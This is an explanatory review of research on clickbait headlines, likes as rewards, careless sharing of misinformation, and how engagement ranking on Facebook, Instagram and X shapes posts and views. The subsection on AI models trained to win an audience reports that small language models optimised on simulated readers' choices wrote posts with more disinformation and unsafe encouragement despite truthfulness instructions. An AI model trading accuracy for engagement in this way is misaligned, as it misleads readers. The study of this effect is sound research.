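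On Facebook, more people shared links without opening them when those links drew more Anger reactions, which suggests these people weren't trying to check the claims. But Love, Sad and the other emotional reactions predicted the same behaviour, so the pattern isn't specific to anger.

### What headline tests show about negative words

The studies described so far compare different stories. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers have used tests in which a news site randomly shows visitors different headlines for the same article and counts the clicks. The largest public collection of these tests comes from Upworthy, an American site known for viral headlines. In one early success, Upworthy replaced the caption "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family" with "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got", which brought in 17 million views.

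*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of Upworthy's tests from 2013 to 2015, covering 53,699 headlines and more than 205 million views. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 percent, and each positive word lowered it by about 1 percent. The average click rate was 1.39 percent, so one negative word brought roughly three more clicks per 10,000 views.

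The table shows how the odds of a click changed when a headline contained one standard deviation more of each feature.

| Feature of the headline | Change in the odds of a click |
|---|---|
| Length | +4% |
| Negative words | +1.5% |
| Sad words | +0.7% |
| Angry words | No clear effect |
| Fearful words | −0.7% |
| Positive words | −0.8% |
| Joyful words | −0.9% |
| Moral words | −2.4% |

Anger and moral language, which make up outrage, did not increase clicks here, although McLoughlin and colleagues found that outrage made people more willing to share. Robertson and colleagues suggest that people click and share for different reasons, since clicking is private and sharing tells others where they stand. In an exploratory part of their analysis, however, headlines whose words suggested outrage or disapproval, each scored as a blend of two basic emotions, did get more clicks.

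### Simple wording and missing information

Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers (2024), in *Reading dies in complexity*, scored headlines for simplicity by their use of common words, readability, informal style and length. They compared the simplest and most complex headline in each of 7,371 tests from the Washington Post and 22,664 from Upworthy. Readers clicked more on the simpler headlines, but the difference in simplicity accounted for only about 0.3 percent of the variation in the difference in click rate at the Post (r = 0.055) and 0.05 percent at Upworthy (r = 0.022).

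Tiny effects can matter to a large publisher. Shulman and colleagues calculate that if 70 million monthly visitors each looked at three stories, raising the click rate from 2.0 to 2.1 percent would bring over 200,000 more readers. But the effect may be less consistent than the average suggests. *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, which also used Upworthy's tests, found no significant effect of readability in its pilot data.

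In a survey experiment, Shulman and colleagues asked 524 members of the public to choose headlines they would read. Participants picked simply worded test headlines more often and later recognised more phrases from them. The 249 professional writers in the study, many of them current or former journalists, showed no such preference. They also did no better than chance at guessing which of two Post headlines had got more clicks.

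Simple wording doesn't necessarily oversimplify. "The Associated Press loaded the candidates in two groups" is simple and accurate, while a difficult sentence can leave out an important qualification. The simplicity score measures only wording, and every headline in a test led to the same article, so these results don't show that readers prefer less nuanced reporting.

The closest evidence on missing information concerns "curiosity gap" headlines, which withhold something so that readers have to click to learn it. *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) lists nine earlier results from laboratories and websites. In three, these headlines put readers off, in two they attracted readers, and in four they had no clear effect. The results may differ partly because researchers sorted headlines into only two groups, clickbait and not clickbait.

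Aubin Le Quéré and Matias instead scored how concrete each headline was on a scale from 0 to 5, by averaging ratings of its words. "Tomato" scores 5 and "idea" 1.62. In 8,977 Upworthy tests, moderately concrete headlines did best. In the test with the vaguest headlines, their model predicted a click rate of 0.91 percent for a more concrete headline and 0.86 percent for a less concrete one. In the test with the most concrete headlines, it predicted 1.17 percent for the vaguer headline and 1.06 percent for the more concrete one.

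Adding detail would have significantly raised clicks in about 9 percent of Upworthy's tests, while removing it would have raised them in about 51 percent. An editor who followed the click counts would therefore have cut detail far more often than added it, at least for Upworthy's audience, which may have liked vague headlines more than most audiences do.

### Why people reject clickbait in surveys and click on it anyway

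An experiment published in November 2026 seems to contradict the idea that a sensational style increases engagement. In *The clickbait paradox*, Vijaykumar (2026) showed 203 adults mock social media posts, some true and some false, in either a plain or a clickbait style. Participants rated how likely they were to like, comment on or share each post, and how truthful and credible it seemed.

Participants said they were unlikely to engage with any of the posts, and even less likely to engage with clickbait. They also reported being less likely to engage with false posts than true ones, except that truth made no difference to sharing. Clickbait styling damaged the credibility of true posts more than that of false ones, so accurate writers may lose the most by using it. The drop in engagement was concentrated among people who knew more about how news media work.

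Surveys and headline tests conflict partly because they count different things. Suppose 1,000 people see a plain headline, and 10 click while the other 990 are indifferent. A clickbait version might attract 13 clicks and annoy the other 987 people. A survey would record a fall in the average rating, but the website would record 30 percent more clicks. On a site that counts only clicks, the annoyed readers don't hurt the writer at the time. On X, they could lower the post's score, but only if the platform predicts that they will press a button such as "not interested".

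Another difference is that Vijaykumar asked about liking, commenting and sharing, while a curiosity gap gives readers a reason to click. Someone can click on a vague headline, find the answer disappointing and not want to recommend it. Stated intentions have their own bias, since people may underreport behaviour they find embarrassing, and asking them to judge whether posts are true may make them more careful than they would be while scrolling. But stated intentions can reveal irritation that click counts miss.

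Readers may also have changed. Upworthy's headlines got fewer clicks over the years, and Robertson and colleagues suggest that the style worked best while it was new. Upworthy's tests ended in 2015, so readers in 2026 have had more than a decade since to learn what to expect from clickbait headlines.

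## What do likes and view counts teach people to write?

Upworthy's editors ran controlled tests to learn which headlines worked. Most people who post have no such tests, but they get a rougher sense of what to say from the like and view counts under each post. They can also learn from those counts how often to post.

### Likes and the timing of posts

A rat that gets food by pressing a lever presses faster when the food comes more often, because it then misses more food with each pause. Psychologists call this kind of adjustment reward learning. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people adjust how quickly they post in the same way, with likes in place of food.

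In a simplified version of their model, someone chooses the gap t between one post and the next. Posting in quick succession takes effort, which costs C ÷ t, where C is how tiresome the person finds posting. Waiting means missing likes, which costs R × t, where R is the average rate at which likes have been coming in. The two costs together are lowest when

t = √(C ÷ R)

If C is 4 and R is 1, the best gap is two days. If likes arrive four times as fast, the best gap shrinks to one day.

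Lindström and colleagues fitted the full model to more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and on three forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. For about 70 percent of the Instagram users, it explained the timing of posts better than a model without learning. When a person's posts had been getting many likes, the gap before their next post was about 18 percent (eight hours) shorter on Instagram and 8 to 18 percent shorter on the forums. On Instagram, a 1 percent rise in the reward rate was associated with a 0.34 percent shorter gap, somewhat less than the 0.5 percent expected if the gap were inversely proportional to the square root of the reward rate.

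These figures alone can't show that likes cause posting, since a holiday can produce both better photographs and more of them. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted for 25 minutes. Each meme received a random number of likes from invented users, from 0 to 9 in one half of the session and from 10 to 19 in the other. Participants waited about 11 percent longer between posts when likes were scarce. Because the likes were random, participants couldn't learn from them which memes were good, and the extra likes only made them post more. On a real platform, a burst of likes for a false post may likewise lead its author to write more posts of every kind.

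### Likes and outrage

For *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues trained a program to recognise moral outrage in tweets and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Users whose outraged tweets had drawn more likes and retweets than usual expressed more outrage afterwards. Twice the feedback for outrage went with only 2 to 3 percent more outrage the next day. Such a small effect would matter mainly if the increases accumulated over months, and the daily figure doesn't show whether they do.

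In two experiments with 240 people, Brady and colleagues controlled the likes on a simulated Twitter. Participants who got more likes for outraged tweets than for neutral ones learned to choose the outraged ones. Real users also copied the people around them. In politically extreme networks, where outrage is common, users paid less attention to likes when deciding whether to express outrage. Newcomers to such a network can quickly see what its members expect, so changing the feedback would probably have the least effect on posts there.

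### Why do people share claims without checking them?

Researchers have three main explanations for careless sharing.

According to the inattention explanation, set out in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, people can often tell true news from false and would rather not spread falsehoods, but they share them anyway because their limited attention is on other things about the post, such as whether it is funny. According to the habit explanation, frequent users press the share button automatically when they see a familiar layout.

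According to the group explanation, people share what will please their own side. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* (2025) describes a version in which moral language signals loyalty to a group and emotional language makes people want to share. It cites an analysis of Twitter debates in which each word that was both moral and emotional raised a tweet's expected retweets by about 20 percent.

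| Explanation | What should reduce false sharing | What would count against the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | A question about accuracy just before sharing | People share claims they have just judged false |
| Habit | Different rewards, or a different layout | Heavy sharers choose as carefully as everyone else |
| Pleasing the group | A different audience | People share claims that hurt their side as readily as claims that help it |

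All three could be true of different people, or of one person at different times of day.

### What happened when accuracy earned the reward

*Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased* (Ceylan, Anderson and Wood, 2023) compared these explanations in four studies with 2,476 Facebook users. Participants saw headlines laid out as Facebook posts and chose whether to share each one. They also rated statements such as "Sharing news on Facebook is something I do without thinking", which gave each person a habit score.

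In the first study, of 200 people, those with strong habits shared 43 percent of the true headlines and 38 percent of the false ones, while those with weak habits shared about 15 and 6 percent. The most habitual 15 percent of participants accounted for 37 percent of the false headlines shared.

The second study tested the inattention explanation by having half of its 839 participants judge the accuracy of every headline before deciding what to share. They shared 9 percent of the false headlines, compared with 13 percent among those who chose what to share first, and both groups shared about the same number of true headlines. This supports the inattention explanation, and *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach* reports similar results from lighter reminders. But people with strong sharing habits still shared far more false headlines than the rest, and Ceylan and colleagues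 concluded that thinking about accuracy does not deter them.

Transparent Replications' *Report #12* (2025), a review by a group that rechecks psychology studies, rejects that conclusion. The study found no sign that the accuracy questions worked less well for habitual sharers. The gap between habitual and other sharers remained, but it would have remained even if the questions had helped everyone equally. The review also notes that the study had no checks for bots or careless respondents. Someone who clicks at random shares true and false headlines equally often and gets a middling habit score, which was high for this group because most people scored near the bottom. A few such people could make habitual sharers look careless about accuracy. Ceylan and colleagues replied that later studies with attention checks gave comparable results.

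Another complaint is that nobody in the second study could belong to the "weak habit" group. Ceylan and colleagues defined the group by a score one standard deviation below the average, which came to 0.87 on a scale that starts at 1. The percentages they gave for it are predictions from a statistical model. They answered that the predictions for the lowest possible score are nearly the same.

The results also depend on how one measures care. In the second study, by the model's estimates, people with strong habits shared 42 percent of true headlines and 26 percent of false ones, while people with weak habits shared 13 percent and 3 percent. People with weak habits were thus more than four times as likely to share a true headline as a false one, compared with 1.6 times for people with strong habits. But the gap in percentage points was wider for strong habits, at 16 points compared with 10.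 If sharing a true headline and skipping a false one both count as right decisions, people with strong habits were right 58 percent of the time and people with weak habits 55 percent. Habitual users share more false headlines, but these figures don't show that they are worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

The third study tested group loyalty with headlines that were all factually correct but each favoured one political side. People with strong sharing habits shared 45 percent of the headlines that agreed with their politics and 16 percent of those that did not. People with weak habits shared 21 percent and 3 percent. Habitual sharers were more willing to share the other side's news, as the habit explanation predicts, but group loyalty still affected them, since they favoured their own side almost three to one.

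In the fourth study, 601 people decided whether to share 80 headlines. One group earned five points whenever they shared a true headline or skipped a false one, and a second group earned points for doing the reverse. The points counted towards a lottery for $20. A control group got no feedback. Everyone then saw 16 new headlines and chose as they normally would, knowing that the points had stopped.

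| Group | True shared in training | False shared in training | True shared afterwards | False shared afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points for accuracy | 72% | 26% | 66% | 24% |
| No points | 45% | 19% | 40% | 24% |
| Points for misinformation | 48% | 43% | 54% | 33% |

After the points stopped, the group that had earned them for accuracy shared many more true headlines than the control group, but exactly as many false ones. Both groups chose from equal numbers of true and false headlines, and 27 percent of what the accuracy group shared was false, compared with 38 percent for the control group. In a feed with a limited number of places, the extra true posts push out some false ones, but readers who see everything their friends share see as many falsehoods as before.

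In *Social media can in fact be made better*, a popular article about the experiment, Anderson, Ceylan and Wood point out that the group rewarded for misinformation told true from false about as well as the control group. They take this as a sign that platforms already encourage people to share attention-getting posts at the expense of accuracy. The result could also mean that the points for misinformation were too weak to teach much, since even during training that group shared slightly more true headlines than false ones.

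Transparent Replications found fewer faults in this study than in the others. *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms* reports six experiments with 951 participants, in which people also shared more discerningly when social rewards and punishments depended on truth. The main limits are practical. The final 16 choices came straight after the training, so they can't show that the effect would last for weeks. The researchers could award points correctly because they knew which headlines were true. A platform would need another way to judge that, and Ceylan and Wood (2026) suggest using feedback from other users in *From likes to trusts*.

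### When the score becomes the goal

The training in the fourth study changed what people shared but not their stated goals. All three groups rated the importance of sharing truthful information at about 6.5 out of 7. In "How Twitter Gamifies Communication" (2021), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that scores such as likes can change people's goals too.

People talk for many reasons, such as to inform, console, persuade, make friends or find out whether they are wrong. These aims are hard to compare, and people often can't tell whether they have achieved them. Games offer relief from this by giving players one clear goal and a score. Twitter scores conversation with likes, retweets and follower counts. These scores record the quick reactions of people who press a button, so a joke that briefly amuses many readers can score far higher than an argument that changes one reader's mind a year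 later.

Nguyen then claims that the clarity is attractive enough for users to start aiming at the score itself. He calls this value capture, in which a person with rich and subtle values replaces them with a simple numerical version. Aiming at a score does no harm in a game, because the other players have agreed to compete and everyone drops the goal when the game ends. On Twitter, the other people in the conversation may not be playing, and the posts have consequences outside it.

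People often ignore likes and view counts or make fun of them. Some post for a dozen friends, and some mute a post once it goes viral. Others chase followers to sell a book without changing their values. For about 30 percent of the Instagram users in Lindström and colleagues' data, likes did not help explain when they posted. Ceylan and colleagues' participants rated attracting attention at only about 3 out of 7.

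Nguyen's argument still holds despite this reply if enough people give in to the temptation, particularly the small minority who write most posts. One result from the fourth study suggests they may. People who began with stronger sharing habits cared more about attracting attention and slightly less about truth. But people who already wanted attention may have formed stronger habits, so the result doesn't show that the scores changed anyone's values.

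### Newsrooms that watch the numbers

Journalists have professional reasons to resist a score, and some have resisted more than others. The sociologist Caitlin Petre spent time at Gawker Media, the New York Times and Chartbeat, a company that sells newsrooms a live display of their traffic. In *All the News That's Fit to Click* (2021), she says the display works much like a game. Journalists found it hard to stop watching, and high numbers pleased them even when they distrusted what the display measured. Gawker showed rankings on office screens and tied bonuses to traffic. At the time of her research, the Times kept most reporters away from the figures and let editors decide how to use them.

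In *Metrics at Work* (2020), the sociologist Angèle Christin compared an American and a French news site. In New York, editors used traffic figures to make decisions, while staff writers mostly treated them as the editors' business. In Paris, editors were more critical of clicks, yet writers worried about them constantly because they saw clicks as a sign of their standing with the public. Both newsrooms had similar software, so staff can draw different lessons from the same numbers depending on how their organisation divides the work and what they think an audience is for. These are close studies of a few workplaces, and they don't measure whether the articles became less accurate.

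### Facebook's 2018 change

Facebook switched to "meaningful social interactions" in January 2018, giving comments and reshares more weight to encourage conversation among friends and family and reduce passive viewing. According to Anderson and colleagues, Facebook's own research found that 38 percent of views of text misinformation and 65 percent of views of photo misinformation came from posts that people had reshared at least twice in a chain.

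According to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, Jonah Peretti, then head of BuzzFeed, wrote to a Facebook official that Facebook's new system was rewarding divisive material. He cited a BuzzFeed list called "21 Things That Almost All White People Are Guilty of Saying", which had drawn thousands of comments and shares. According to the same documents, parties in several European countries told Facebook that they had shifted towards attacking their opponents. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had taken its posts from half negative to 80 percent negative.

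Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed, and that any ranking formula can promote some objectionable posts. It also said it had reduced the weight of predicted comments and shares for posts about politics and health. In its point about divisions, Facebook was answering a broader accusation than the parties had made. They had said that the formula changed what they wrote.

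Their account is specific and comes from people who controlled the posts, but it has weaknesses as evidence. A party has a motive to blame the algorithm for its own nasty posts, and the Polish figure is the team's own estimate. Nobody compared the parties' Facebook posts with their leaflets or speeches from the same months, which might have become more negative too.

### AI models trained to win an audience

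People adjust to feedback over weeks or months, but developers can train a language model on an audience's choices much faster. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, this way. The title refers to a god who demands sacrifices, a common image for competition that leaves everyone worse off.

In the social media version of the experiment, a model wrote two posts about the same news article. Another AI model played twenty readers with different personalities, each of whom picked the post they preferred. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the winning posts. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments. They instructed the writing models to remain truthful and used a separate AI model to check the posts for disinformation against the original articles.

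The most quoted result is that a 7.5 percent gain in engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation. Both figures describe Qwen trained by the second method. Its posts won 57.5 percent of contests with those of the untrained model, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent. Llama's posts won 52.4 percent of contests, but their rate of disinformation fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent. The average rate for the two models was 4.7 percent before training and 5.2 percent after it.

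After training, both models more often wrote posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour. Disinformation also became more common in the campaign messages they wrote for political candidates, rising from 5.7 to 7.2 percent for Qwen and from 5.1 to 6.4 percent for Llama. Some errors in the social media posts were small, such as a trained model changing a bombing's death toll from "at least 78" to 80. El and Zou tested only the sales pitches on human readers, who chose the trained Llama's version 56 percent of the time. The social media results come entirely from tests on simulated readers.

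*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated writers competing for places in an AI-generated ranking, as website owners do when they rewrite pages so that AI search tools will cite them. It started with 20 questions in each of six subject areas, such as retail, news and debate, and five to ten documents for each question. In every round, one AI model ranked the documents, and a simple statistical test found the five features, out of 25, that best distinguished the top tenth, such as length, readability or the number of statistics. A second AI model then rewrote about 29 percent of the other documents to match the top tenth. Gao and colleagues examined the changes after 20 rounds.

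A third model judged quality. At first, documents that resembled the winners tended to be slightly better than the others. This correlation, which can range from −1 to 1, fell in all six areas, by an average of 0.068. The drop was largest for general web questions (0.107) and smallest for books (0.018). When Gao and colleagues told the rewriting model to aim at randomly chosen features instead, the correlation changed much less, so rewriting alone doesn't explain the drop.

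The documents did not clearly get worse. Average quality barely changed in several areas and rose in retail, and only 3.4 percent of the audited rewrites contained invented facts. But the winning features became a weaker sign of quality, as Goodhart's law describes, so readers can rely on them less even if nobody has lied. The ranking model stayed fixed in the simulation, though real platforms often revise theirs, and CHASE imitates AI search rather than a social feed.

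### Ranking can change what people write without changing readers' beliefs

Most experiments on feeds test whether a ranked feed changes the person reading it, and their results differ. In the commentary *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that ranking also changes what people post. Ranking rewards some messages, and people who post learn which ones spread, so over time the supply of messages available to everyone changes. Posts could get worse during a three-month experiment even if readers' opinions didn't change.

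The mix of posts on a platform can change even if no writer learns anything. *Creating a Cost to Spread Misinformation on Social Media* (Margolin and Wang, 2025) describes "propagation hunting", in which users who face no penalty for misleading others post many messages to find the few that go viral, without needing to know why those succeed. Writers who get no response may also give up, which leaves more of the feed to those whose style the ranking favors.

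An experiment that changes the feeds of a small group of readers can't detect how ranking affects what people write. Suppose an author's angry posts reach 10,000 people in a ranked feed and calm ones reach 6,000, while either kind reaches 5,000 in a chronological feed. If researchers move 1 percent of readers to the chronological feed, angry posts still reach 9,950 people and calm ones 5,990. The author has almost as much reason to write angrily as before, and the people in the experiment still read posts written for the ranked feed.

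To test Clementson's argument, researchers would have to follow writers. A platform could randomly choose some authors, change how it ranks their posts for all their readers, and track the accuracy, tone and number of the posts those authors write over several months. This design has a flaw, because authors in the two groups would compete for places in the same feeds. Researchers could instead compare authors who post on two platforms before and after one of them changes its formula, as Facebook did in 2018. They would need to count the authors who joined or quit and measure how those who stayed had changed.

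The existing evidence covers separate steps in this argument. Experiments by Lindström, Brady, Ceylan and their colleagues show that feedback changes behaviour, but they used simulated platforms. The European parties described a change in their own posts, but nobody measured it independently. None of these studies tested the main prediction of Clementson's argument, that posts across a whole platform become less accurate after its ranking changes.

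## Do users want what engagement ranking shows them, and does it change their views?

Platforms can answer the charge that ranking rewards the wrong posts by arguing that it gives people what they want. The feed is built from users' own past reactions, and nobody forces them to argue with a stranger or watch a video to the end. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which are inferred from what people do, from stated preferences, which are what people say they want when asked. Engagement-based ranking relies almost entirely on revealed preferences.

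### The case for trusting reactions

People often misreport what they like, sometimes to look serious. Someone who tells a survey that they want more foreign news may skip every foreign story, and a platform that relied on the survey would build a feed that this person doesn't use. What people spend time on is some evidence of what they want, because they could have spent that time on something else.

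In Twitter's own randomized tests, users also spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. An independent experiment in 2023, reported by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, also found that the ranked feed raised engagement. Before the experiment, 76 percent of participants used the ranked feed. That share probably overstates how much people prefer the ranked feed, because it is the default and users have to choose the chronological one.

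The R Street Institute also argues that accuracy and engagement need not conflict. It cites research in which feedback based on trust instead of popularity led people to share more accurate information and to engage more. If that holds on real platforms, a company could improve accuracy without losing money. But users can punish a platform for serving them badly only if they notice, and people who keep scrolling may not notice for a long time.

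### Impulsive and considered wants

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan question whether people's behavior shows what they want. They model a user with two sets of preferences, one impulsive and one considered. The user often decides on impulse, post by post, whether to keep scrolling, but uses considered judgment to decide whether the time was well spent. The platform observes only the scrolling, so it can't tell which set of preferences produced it.

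Suppose each post takes a minute to read, and the reader values a minute spent on anything else at 1 unit. The feed has eight posts worth 3 units each, followed by an endless supply worth nothing. A reader who decides deliberately stops after the eighth post, having gained 24 units from the posts and given up 8 units of time, a net gain of 16. Now suppose the platform makes it hard to stop, so that after the eighth post and each later one, the reader impulsively continues to the next with probability p. The expected number of extra posts is p ÷ (1 − p).

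| Chance that impulse wins after each post | Expected minutes on the feed | Net value to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 16 |
| 50% | 9 | 15 |
| 90% | 17 | 7 |
| 95% | 27 | −3 |

In the last row, the reader spends more than three times as long on the feed and would have been better off not opening it. A feed with 27 good posts would also hold the reader for 27 minutes, but its net value would be 54. An engineer who looked only at minutes would rate the two feeds equally.

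The example also shows when the platforms' defence works. A reader who expects to lose 3 units has a reason to delete the app, and then the platform loses too. In the third row, the reader still gains overall and stays, but gets less than half the value the feed could have provided. A test lasting a week or two may also record the extra minutes and miss the later departures.

Considered judgment isn't always a better guide than engagement, since someone may be glad afterwards to have read an upsetting post they would never have asked for. The model shows only that engagement can mislead, so the next step is to ask people about the posts ranking picks for them.

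### What Twitter users thought of their own feeds

Milli and colleagues did this over two weeks in February 2023, with 806 American users who took part up to four times each. Efstratiou and colleagues later used this study's recordings to compare the visibility of individual accounts. A browser extension saved the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking chose for each participant, while a cover kept the participant from reading them early. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. They combined the two sets in random order and asked participants what emotions each author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, whether it was political, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

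The table gives the difference between the ranked and the chronological feed in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers normally vary.

| What participants reported | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Author expresses sadness | +0.22 |
| Tweet leans strongly left or right | +0.24 |
| Tweet is hostile to the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
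| Reader feels angry | +0.27 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Of the political tweets in the ranked feeds, 62 percent expressed anger and 46 percent expressed hostility towards the other side, compared with 52 and 38 percent in the chronological feeds. Readers reported more of all four emotions in the survey, including anger, sadness and anxiety, after seeing the ranked feed. Milli and colleagues had expected it to leave readers happier and less angry, reasoning that pleasant feelings bring users back.

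People spend more time on the ranked feed, but participants wanted its tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones, and they wanted its political tweets less than the chronological feed's. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's argument predicts this gap between what people spend time on and what they want, and the gap is widest for politics.

Tweets from a reader's political opponents made up 16 percent of the political tweets in the ranked feed, compared with 11 percent in the chronological feed. Readers' opinion of their opponents fell when they saw the ranked feed.

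### What happens when stated preferences set the order

Milli and colleagues then constructed a hypothetical third feed. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty tweets. This feed had less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-ranked feed, and more happiness.

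The stated-preference feed was less partisan and hostile than the ranked one, mostly because it had fewer tweets by the reader's opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own camp. It had about as many attacks on the opponents as the ranked feed, so people asked to reflect seem to have objected mainly to insults aimed at their own side. Readers' feelings about either side did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

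Partisan feeds may not come from impulse alone. Amanda Agan and colleagues found that on Facebook, ranking by engagement showed people more of their own racial or religious group than ranking by stated preference did. Milli and colleagues found the opposite for political groups, so people's preference for their own party may persist on reflection more than their preference for their own race or religion.

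A small change to the method avoided the side effect. Participants had only three possible answers, so many tweets tied, and the first version broke ties at random. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile, and readers saw no more of their own side than in the other feeds. By their own account, participants wanted the tweets chosen this way just as much, because they had given tied tweets the same answer.

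The test drew on about twenty tweets per person, half of them picked by engagement ranking, so it may have missed courteous opponents whom readers would have welcomed. Nobody used the stated-preference feed, so it is unknown whether people would have opened the app less often. Participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The results were similar when an AI model, rather than the participants, labeled the tweets' emotions and politics. The study did not measure accuracy, so a calmer feed could still contain false claims.

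### X's feed compared with its users' values

When people are asked about individual tweets, their answers reflect their mood at that moment. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked about basic values, which are more settled. In September and October 2024, they surveyed 715 American X users on 19 values, such as tradition, tolerance, security and care for others, using a long-established psychological scale. They also collected each person's "For You" and "Following" feeds and annotated the values that the posts expressed.

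Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values, but the posts that ranking amplified tended to go against those values. The researchers wrote in an article republished by Stuff that the feed was most likely to boost posts about upholding tradition, following rules or keeping society safe, and most likely to hold back posts about caring for people, being dependable or protecting nature.

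The researchers attribute the mismatch to replies. People mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values, but often replied to things that didn't. Replies had a much larger influence on the feed than their share of interactions, which was only 6.8 percent according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026).

X's published weights make this plausible. Suppose that predicted reactions match actual ones on average and that every interaction other than a reply is a like. With the 2023 weights of 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like, replies would supply about two thirds of the combined score. With the August 2026 reply weight of 5, they would supply about 42 percent. Nobody outside X knows which weights applied in autumn 2024, so the calculation shows only that a rare reaction can dominate the score.

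The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. The researchers' evidence suggests that Democrats objected more to the posts they replied to, which would strengthen the loop. Epstein told 404 Media that the cause needs more research, since X might simply have more right-wing content.

The study was observational, so it can't prove that replies caused the mismatch. A reply to an opponent is also an ambiguous sign of what someone wants. Some people enjoy an argument, and others feel a duty to answer claims they consider harmful. Such people might not want a platform to hide the posts they answer.

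X has since changed the formula. Its former head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote in August 2026 that X had known people who replied angrily to posts were shown more posts like them. He said that a month earlier X had given predicted replies to friends' posts a "15x boost", which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, though outsiders can't check that effect. In the August code, the reply weight is 20 between mutual followers and 5 otherwise, which suggests that X added 15 to the weight rather than multiplying it by 15.

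*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports experiments with 141 and 250 participants in which users set weights on the values they wanted to see in their feeds. The resulting feeds reflected those values and differed substantially from the users' engagement-ranked feeds. Epstein warns that such feeds could become a new kind of echo chamber, in which people see only their own values.

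### Field experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X

A feed can show people posts they don't want without changing their opinions. Researchers have tested whether this happens by changing real users' feeds for weeks or months. The table lists the main experiments.

| Platform and year | What the researchers changed | Length | What happened to the feed | Effect on people's views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
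| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one | 3 months | More political posts and more from untrustworthy sources | None detected |
| Facebook, 2020 | Removed reshared posts | 3 months | Much less political news, including from untrustworthy sources | None detected, but people knew less news |
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Removed most posts from sources that fact-checkers had repeatedly faulted | 3 months | About 70 percent less from those sources | None detected |
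| X, 2023 | Moved users of the chronological feed to the ranked one | 7 weeks | Fewer news outlets, more activists and entertainment | Small shift towards conservative positions |
| X, 2023 | Moved users of the ranked feed to the chronological one | 7 weeks | More news outlets | None detected |

Academics and Meta ran the 2020 experiments together around the US presidential election, and Meta has changed its feeds many times since. Users moved to a chronological feed spent less time on the apps, which supports the claim that people use ranked feeds more. They also saw more posts from untrustworthy sources, so removing the ranking did not by itself make the feed more trustworthy. Neither this change nor removing reshares had a detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes.

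In the University of Warsaw's *Content exposure on social media*, Magdalena Wojcieszak, one of the academics, interprets these studies as showing that changes to the algorithms hugely affect what people see and do in their feeds but don't affect their political opinions. Most people take little interest in politics, and those who see a lot of misinformation already hold firm views and may seek it out.

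A stronger treatment did have an effect. In a related experiment, researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users and paid about a quarter of them to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election. According to *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Li, Bond and colleagues, 2026), those who left Facebook recognised fewer current events but became better at telling true claims from false ones. Facebook had apparently been exposing them to both news and falsehoods.

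### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment without X's cooperation. They recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov in July 2023, assigned each at random to the ranked or the chronological feed, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 85 percent said they had mostly or always used the assigned feed. The researchers also recorded the first 100 posts that several hundred participants would have seen in each feed.

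Posts from news organisations made up about 27 percent of the chronological feed and 11 percent of the ranked one. This fits the losses that Efstratiou and colleagues measured for the Associated Press a few months earlier. Ranking raised activists' share from 21.5 to 27.3 percent and entertainment accounts' share from 42 to 52 percent. Conservative posts gained more from ranking than liberal ones.

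Participants who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved towards conservative positions on several current issues. About 25 percent of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were also 7.4 percentage points more likely to have a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Across all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95 percent interval: 0.04 to 0.21). Party identification and hostility between political camps did not change.

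Participants who switched from the ranked to the chronological feed did not change their views. This group was about three times as large as the one that switched the other way, so the study would probably have detected a shift of similar size.

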